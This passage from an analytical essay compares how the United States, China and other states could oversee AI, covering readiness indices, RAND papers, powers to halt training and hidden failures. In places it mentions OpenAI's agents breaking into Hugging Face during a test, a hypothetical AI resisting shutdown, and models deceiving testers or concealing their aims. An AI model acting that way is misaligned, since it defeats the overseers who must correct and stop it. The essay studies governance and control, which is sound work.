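The June order directed prosecutors to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI agents to break into computers. But the main federal hacking law may not have applied, because it punishes intentional access and OpenAI had meant to run a test. California's reporting duty under SB 53 may not have applied either, because the law's definition of a critical incident mostly covers death, injury and a raised risk of catastrophe. A president might have tried to use emergency powers to stop the training, but OpenAI could have challenged that in court.

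OpenAI's pauses were costly, which is some evidence for the administration's view that companies will restrain themselves. It is hard to tell how much OpenAI acted out of caution and how much out of fear of regulators, lawsuits or its own customers. Whatever its motives, the company itself decided when the danger had passed. A rival with less money or more confidence could have kept training, and no official could have stopped it on safety grounds alone.

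Two of the bills before Congress would change that in extreme cases. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu plans to push for, would require companies to have the technical means to shut down their systems, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A break-in that injured nobody might not qualify under either bill. In that case, OpenAI would still have controlled every decision it controlled in July, though audits and compulsory reports would have given officials more information.

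Reporting rules are limited because the deadline is counted from when a company notices the problem. Under the 48-hour deadline that House Democrats asked for, OpenAI would have had to report by 22 July, nine days after the attack ended. To act sooner, the government would need its own way to detect such an attack and trace it to a developer. CISA would be an obvious agency to do this, but it has been losing staff.

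## How outside observers judge which states can handle AI

China can freeze a robotaxi company's expansion but gives its unemployed little support. The United States can investigate its AI companies, but no official can order one to stop training a model. Judging which country is better prepared for AI requires weighing strengths and weaknesses like these against one another. Some organisations do this by giving every country a score. Other observers look at how societies coped in the past, or ask how a particular government would behave if it had a very powerful system.

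### Two country rankings

The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, and in late October 2026 its website still listed the 2025 edition as the newest. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who wrote the corrected version of that edition, assess 195 countries on 69 indicators. Earlier editions asked how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The new one asks how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, and it groups the indicators into six pillars:

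- policy capacity, the ability to design AI policies and pay for them;
- governance, which covers principles and structures that protect people's rights while AI spreads;
- AI infrastructure, meaning computing power, networks and data;
- public sector adoption, or how well the government tests AI in its own services and extends what works;
- development and diffusion, which covers the AI industry and the supply of skilled people;
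- resilience, the ability to manage the social, economic and environmental effects of AI and to watch for new risks to safety and security.

The *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has a narrower purpose. According to its documentation, it measures how ready 174 economies were in 2023 to adopt AI, whether or not they could invent it. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is a simple average of four parts: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics.

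The table compares China and the United States with Denmark, whose level of trust was the benchmark in the 177-country COVID-19 study. The IMF scores come from IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*.

| | United States | China | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oxford Insights 2025, rank** | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Policy capacity | 92.50 | 92.50 | 92.50 |
| Governance | 82.50 | 91.14 | 94.02 |
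| AI infrastructure | 91.77 | 78.36 | 59.51 |
| Public sector adoption | 92.87 | 49.02 | 85.26 |
| Development and diffusion | 88.16 | 74.67 | 58.91 |
| Resilience | 78.28 | 77.34 | 90.01 |
| **IMF 2023, score** | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

### How little public support counts

None of the six Oxford Insights pillars is about trust or legitimacy, although some of the 69 indicators may reflect them indirectly. Iida and colleagues say that their measures account for whether governments uphold people's rights and avoid eroding social institutions, but the public could still distrust a government that does both. *Data Critique*, a project page from the University of California, Los Angeles, similarly criticized the 2024 edition, saying it overlooked the public's acceptance of AI because that is hard to measure.

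The IMF index has no measure of trust either. The closest it has is "voice and accountability", a World Bank rating of how freely people can choose and criticise their government, which makes up at most a twelfth of the score. People who have these freedoms may still distrust their government.

Help for people who lose their jobs counts for even less. The share of the population that social protection covers is one of 11 indicators in one of the IMF's four parts, so it contributes about 2.3 per cent of the score, slightly less than the number of fixed telephone lines, which contributes about 2.5 per cent. Countries also score higher if individual firms set wages, because this makes it easier to adopt AI, though the IMF concedes that centralised bargaining could help workers retrain and protect their rights.

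### What the scores can support

The Oxford Insights ranking depends heavily on how much each of its six pillars counts. A plain average gives the United States 87.7, Denmark 80.0 and China 77.2. But China ranks three places above Denmark, so the index must give extra weight to infrastructure or to development and diffusion, the only pillars where China outscores Denmark. Someone who cared mostly about resilience would rank Denmark well above both China and the United States.

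China's position also depends on its very low score for public sector adoption. Iida and colleagues warn that outsiders have little information about how the Chinese government uses AI, and they think China would place higher if the information were complete. If China matched Denmark on that pillar, its plain average would rise to 83.2 and it would overtake Denmark.

Small differences in rank mean little. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported the results of the original December edition, which ranked China sixth and the Philippines 49th. Oxford Insights then found errors in its scores, and the corrected edition a month later ranked China eighth and the Philippines 43rd. China had ranked 23rd in 2024, but the index measured something different that year, so the rise doesn't show how much China improved.

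Resilience is the closest either ranking comes to measuring whether a state can absorb disruption. China and the United States score within one point of each other on it, although they would respond to mass redundancies very differently. Kenya scores 70.74, ahead of the Netherlands (66.61), Finland (62.00) and Sweden (61.17), even though a Finnish call-centre worker who loses her job can expect far more support than a Kenyan one. Kenya's membership of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes may have helped its score.

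The governance scores are more plausible. China scores higher than the United States, which fits China's compulsory safety assessments and registration of algorithms. But a high score for having principles and structures is weak evidence that an inspector could make a developer stop.

The IMF scores do not clearly show an effect of trust. A World Bank blog post describes a 2025 study by Mandon that compared each country's score with the score predicted by its economic complexity, roughly the sophistication of what it produces. Denmark, Norway and Finland scored higher than predicted, while the United States did not stand out. That pattern would fit an effect of trust, but Japan was also among the ten rich economies that beat the prediction, and only 41 per cent of Japanese people trust their country to regulate AI. All ten also have good schools and networks, which directly raise their scores.

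The IMF advises against using its index to rank countries, partly because many of the indicators are subjective impressions. Rankings of pandemic preparedness, which also rated institutions and equipment, failed to predict which countries would have the fewest infections. No comparable crisis has yet tested the AI rankings.

### Societies that gained from earlier technologies

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, takes a broader view of national strength. In a January 2026 paper he argued that a country's advantage in AI will depend on its society as much as on its technology. The idea builds on his earlier RAND study, *The Societal Foundations of National Competitiveness* (2022), which identified seven characteristics of successful societies:

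- national ambition and will;
- a unified national identity;
- opportunity that citizens share;
- an active state;
- effective institutions;
- a habit of learning and adapting;
- diversity and pluralism.

Several of the seven factors would affect public support, though it is not one of them. Workers who think they have a fair chance of a new job have less reason to oppose the software that replaced them, and people who feel part of one nation may be more willing to pay for strangers to retrain. Effective institutions would help a government keep its promises, and in Levi's account willing compliance depends on its doing so.

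Mazarr's evidence includes comparative research and historical cases from ancient Rome to industrial Britain and the Soviet Union. In his view, the United States won the Cold War because it was the more competitive society, and he counts greater legitimacy among its advantages. This case is important for AI because the Soviet Union had excellent scientists and for a time led the world in space, yet failed to turn that ability into lasting prosperity.

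History of this kind is better at suggesting causes than at testing them. A study that starts with famous powers selects countries that succeeded, so it will find whatever they had in common, including things that did not matter. A strong national identity in nine out of ten great powers would mean little if nine out of ten failed states had one too. Including the Soviet Union and other powers that declined helps, but researchers would also need to examine ordinary countries that had most of the seven characteristics and never became powerful.

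There are also too few cases to separate the effects of the seven characteristics. Even if each were simply present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations, far more than the number of great powers in any historical survey. In practice each is a matter of degree, and a historian who knows that Britain industrialised first may rate its institutions as more effective than someone who did not know this would. Cornell and colleagues' study of interwar democracies is more convincing on this point because its measure was fixed in advance.

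The seven qualities can also conflict. A government that silences minorities might strengthen national unity but lose the pluralism that would have exposed its mistakes. The list has no rule for how much of one quality a country should give up for another. China and the United States differ most on this choice.

Despite these objections, there is still a case for looking beyond technology, since even the rankings include schools and laws as well as computers. The claim that these particular seven characteristics can predict which societies will do best is less convincing. In past rivalries, societies had decades to benefit from their strengths. Rivals might not have that long if the first country with very advanced AI could quickly gain an overwhelming military advantage.

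### Gains minus the cost of accidents

National advantage is also a poor measure of whether a state handles AI well, because a country might gain an advantage by releasing a dangerous model early. Jackson (2026) accounts for this in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, by subtracting the harm done by accidents, misuse and social disruption from a country's gains. This includes harm from the displacement of workers, whose anger could turn violent.

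The pentathlon consists of five races that other RAND researchers had described: to develop artificial general intelligence, to spread AI through the economy, to dominate the world market, to gain military power, and to avoid a disastrous competition in cutting safety. Jackson argues that the ability to limit damage helps in all five. The race to reach advanced AI first is short, but the benefits and accidents arrive over many years afterwards.

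Jackson expects accidents, based on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on "normal accidents". Perrow argued that the parts of a complex system can fail in combinations nobody foresaw. If the parts are also tightly connected, with little spare time or capacity, a failure spreads before anyone understands it, and some accidents become inevitable however good the safety devices are. AI agents act quickly and often unpredictably, and companies are adding them to power grids, payment networks and other systems that were already complicated. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

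A country that gets advanced AI later could still come out ahead. Suppose AI produces gains of 100 a year for any country that has it. Country A gets it first but loses 60 a year to accidents and disruption, so it keeps 40. Country B gets it three years later but loses only 30 a year, so it keeps 70. By *t* years after A gets AI, A has gained 40*t* and B has gained 70(*t* − 3). The two are equal after seven years, and B is ahead from then on.

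This assumes that each country suffers only from its own accidents. If failures in A's systems also reduce B's total by 20 a year from the start, B's total is 70(*t* − 3) − 20*t*, and it needs 21 years to catch up instead of seven. B would therefore have to protect itself against other countries' mistakes as well as being careful at home. That is one reason Jackson thinks resilience becomes more important as accidents become more likely to spread.

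Public support has a clearer role here than in the rankings. Jackson draws on civil defence and preparations for terrorism after 2001, including the "See Something, Say Something" campaign, which asked the public to report suspicious behaviour. A similar campaign for AI would need people to believe that reporting a faulty system was worth the effort. The trial in Sierra Leone's clinics suggests that a government can build that belief before a crisis.

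Jackson does not estimate any country's actual gains or losses. His four scenarios assume that AI is very beneficial and vary only the damage, and he deliberately ignores who within a country gains and who loses. That omission matters for a government that depends on its public, because a country could have a large net gain while owners of AI companies kept the profits and the losses fell on laid-off workers, who could vote, strike or riot. The approach also cannot help with a disaster so large that no country recovers from it.

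### Would a party intent on power act early?

Some researchers fear that a future AI system could pursue its own goals and resist being shut down. Observers disagree most sharply about how China and the United States would handle this kind of disaster. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's elite, suggested on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the Chinese Communist Party would be alert to the danger because it treats anything it cannot control as a threat to its rule. On this view, the party would put people inside ministries and companies to watch for such a system and stop it early.

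The argument does not require the party to have good intentions, because the more it cares about keeping power, the more reason it has to stop a machine that might take that power away. The party is also used to giving companies orders, whereas American officials are reluctant to interfere with private firms and have little legal power to do so. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the US government seriously considers slowing a dangerous project only after a whistleblower leaks a memo about it. OpenAI controlled most decisions after the attack on Hugging Face, which makes that part of the story fairly believable.

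Supporters of this view can point to cases in which China accepted slower AI progress for something its leaders value. The robotaxi freeze and the court rulings on dismissal protected jobs. China has also been reluctant to accept advanced Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let it buy, probably because it wants to build up a domestic industry, even though the chips would have helped its developers. None of these cases shows that Chinese leaders would recognise a dangerous model.

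A party looking for threats to itself may also look for the wrong signs. It would quickly notice a chatbot that criticised its leaders, but it might consider a system loyal if it gave flawless answers about party history while concealing its own aims. And a leader who feared an uncontrollable AI might fear an American one more, so he could keep developing AI to compete with the United States.

### Officials who hide bad news

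An early warning is useful only if it reaches someone with the power to act, and autocracies often punish the people who deliver one. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) recounts a Chinese example. Zhao Gao, a chancellor of the Qin dynasty, wanted to revolt but was unsure the court would obey him, so he brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept quiet, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had told the truth, and after that nobody at court dared to contradict him. The emperor still had the right to give orders, but he could no longer rely on anything his officials told him.

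The same problem was deadlier in the Soviet Union. In 1983, engineers noticed a dangerous flaw in the control rods of a reactor similar to Chernobyl's. Chernobyl's operators still did not get an adequate warning before their reactor exploded in 1986, even though the state had plenty of officials and inspectors and wanted to avoid a nuclear disaster.

An engineer at a Chinese laboratory who found that a model was deceiving its testers would face similar difficulties. She would have to tell her manager, who might have promised a successful launch, and each person above him could soften the report or withhold it. The party officials stationed in the company might not want to admit that they had missed the problem. If she went to the press or posted a warning online, she could get into serious trouble. She would have to hope that her warning reached the leadership privately and that someone there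 understood it.

Her American counterpart could go to a journalist, a member of Congress or a court. Outside researchers can also publish criticism of the most powerful companies, as METR did within seven weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. This openness is an advantage, but it helps less if nobody has the authority to act on what they read. American companies also have reasons to keep quiet, such as the risk of lawsuits and falling share prices. They also cannot disclose what they have not noticed, and OpenAI was slow to trace the attack to its own agents.

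Fear does not always silence Chinese officials. The experiment with requests for welfare payments found that county officials who worry about protests have a reason to listen to complaints. But officials can easily see when a protest is likely, while only a few engineers might know about a model's hidden aims.

### Danger from an AI that obeys

An AI that fully obeys its owner would raise a different problem. The party could use it to watch everyone and replace human soldiers, which would put the narrow corridor out of reach. The tools it had built to restrain a disobedient AI would also help it do this. The strongest argument for American leadership is that voters, courts and a free press can stop a government from using AI in this way.

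Even in a democracy, a president, a general or a company would operate an AI system and could use it to stay in power. People who reach high office in any country tend to want power. The US government would probably take control of a company's project if it came to see the project as a decisive weapon. AI could also replace many of the people who might refuse a president's unlawful orders.

That is a reason for doubt, but the political system still matters. American voters took both houses of Congress away from the president's party in November 2026, and Chinese voters cannot do anything similar. The research on oil also found that countries that were already fairly democratic did not usually become less so after discovering oil. Checks that work at the start give people some chance to demand limits before anyone has such a system, but they may not survive if they are first tested after someone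 has one.

Much of the dispute comes down to which danger is more likely. In a hypothetical comparison, let *q* be the probability that advanced AI turns out to be uncontrollable. State X would stop such a system 60 per cent of the time and state Y 40 per cent. If the AI is controllable, X has a 30 per cent chance of using it to establish permanent dictatorship, and Y has a 10 per cent chance. Suppose also that permanent dictatorship is half as bad as losing control of the AI. The expected harm from each state, as a share of the harm from losing control, is then:

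- X: 0.4*q* + 0.5 × 0.3 × (1 − *q*)
- Y: 0.6*q* + 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − *q*)

X is the safer choice only if *q* is greater than one-third. For someone who thinks dictatorship is as bad as losing control, the threshold is one-half. But if Y were as likely as X to become a dictatorship, X would be safer whenever *q* is above zero. A person who doubts that American democracy would survive such power might therefore prefer China without thinking well of its ruling party.

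All of these numbers are invented, and the first pair is the most doubtful. The claim that China would be more likely to stop an uncontrollable system rests on what the party wants, but Chernobyl and the story of the deer give reasons to doubt that it would find out in time. There is currently better reason to think that China could enforce an order to stop than that it would know when to give one. No known case tests the claim, because neither government has yet had to stop a model that its developer could not control.

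### Why capable states may have fewer visible failures

Niu gives observers a reason to be wary of simply counting each country's AI failures instead of making such predictions. Using a panel of countries from 2016 to 2024, he compared publicly recorded AI failures with indicators of state capacity and how far each government had digitised its administration. After he allowed for the growth of each country's AI sector, countries with more capacity and more digital government had fewer publicly visible failures.

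The obvious explanation is that capable states make fewer mistakes. Niu proposes another, which he calls the Chancellor Trap. When AI software finds the documents, ranks them and drafts the recommendation, the official who signs it may never see the original records. Approving a polished draft also takes much less effort than checking it. The official keeps formal authority, but the software and the people who manage it increasingly determine the decision. A well-organised office can also correct errors quietly, so fewer of them become public or give anyone a reason to object.

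He finds precedents in Chinese history besides the Qin court. Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders because the regular bureaucracy was slow. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to decide which reports the emperor read first, which gave them a large say in what the government did. A program that sorts a benefits office's cases could gain similar influence, since an official with time for 20 files a day will probably never open those at the bottom of the list.

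A country may have few publicly known failures because it has few failures or because few of them become public. If country C has 100 failures and 40 per cent become public, the record shows 40. If country D has 200 failures and 10 per cent become public, the record shows 20. D looks twice as safe as C, although it has twice as many failures.

Niu calls his statistical work a plausibility probe and does not claim to measure how safe AI is in any country. An association across countries cannot show that AI-drafted paperwork kept failures out of sight. Censorship or a shortage of technology journalists could have the same effect without any AI. The paperwork explanation also fits government offices better than private firms, because a digital bureaucracy has no obvious way to absorb the mistakes of a company's chatbot. His result is a good reason not to treat a short list of incidents as proof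 of safety, but it is much weaker evidence that capable governments are hiding anything.

Independent audits could help separate the two explanations. Suppose a country's public record lists 40 failures, and auditors who choose systems at random find 50, including 10 of those 40. The auditors have then found a quarter of the publicly known failures. If they also found a quarter of the others, the true total would be about 200 (50 × 4), and only one failure in five would have become public. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The method assumes that being on one list makes a failure no more likely to be on the other. But large failures are easier for everyone to find and so more likely to be on both lists, which means the true total would probably be higher than 200.

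The same problem affects comparisons between China and the United States. The attack on Hugging Face would count against the United States in any list of incidents, but outsiders know the details because two companies and a research organisation published their findings. A similar attack inside a Chinese company might never appear on the list. Ranking countries higher for having fewer incidents would also give governments a reason to discourage reporting.

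Niu recommends "auditable friction", deliberate steps that make officials check the record and leave evidence that they did. For example, a benefits office that uses software to recommend decisions could make staff read the full file before seeing the recommendation in a random one in 50 cases. This would slow the office slightly and probably expose more errors, so the office might seem to be getting worse even though it was becoming safer.

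### What a sound assessment would record

A better assessment would separate the things that rankings combine. The first three rows of the table are mostly about absorbing disruption, the next three about controlling advanced AI, and the rest apply to both.

| What to record | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Help for displaced workers | Share who receive benefits, how much of their wages these replace, and how soon they arrive |
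| Willing compliance | Violations found in random inspections, compared between places with similar penalties |
| Trust and legitimacy | Separate survey questions, with list experiments where criticism is dangerous |
| Authority over developers | Legal power to inspect a model and halt its training, and whether developers have obeyed such orders |
| Technical ability | Number of officials who can test a model without its developer's help |
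| Speed of detection | Days between a serious failure and the government learning of it |
| Visibility of failures | Share of the failures found by independent auditors that were already public |
| Limits on leaders | Cases in which courts, legislators or voters overruled the people who control AI, and whether they gave way |
| Harm to other countries | Cost of a country's AI accidents that people abroad have to bear |

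Adding these scores up would repeat the problem with the existing rankings, because strength in one row cannot always make up for weakness in another. A government might score 0.9 for legal authority over developers and 0.9 for technical ability, but 0 for willingness because its ministers are unwilling to confront a large company. Its average would be a respectable 0.6, though it would never stop a dangerous model. Multiplying the three scores gives 0, which is more accurate. Strengths can offset weaknesses in benefits for displaced workers, where generous payments to most people are still valuable even if some claimants have to wait.

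Some entries in a table comparing states could be filled in now, such as the lack of any federal power in the United States to halt a training run. China has shown that it can restrict companies that need permits, but it is hard to count its failures or measure its people's trust. A table should leave those cells blank or give a wide range, which a ranking can't do because it has to assign every country a position.

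Assessors could also test their judgement by publishing predictions before a crisis. They might predict, for example, how many days each government will take to learn of the next serious AI accident on its territory, and what share of workers will be receiving benefits three months after losing their jobs in a large round of redundancies. If countries with high ratings did no better than the rest, governments would know not to rely on the ratings when deciding what to fix.
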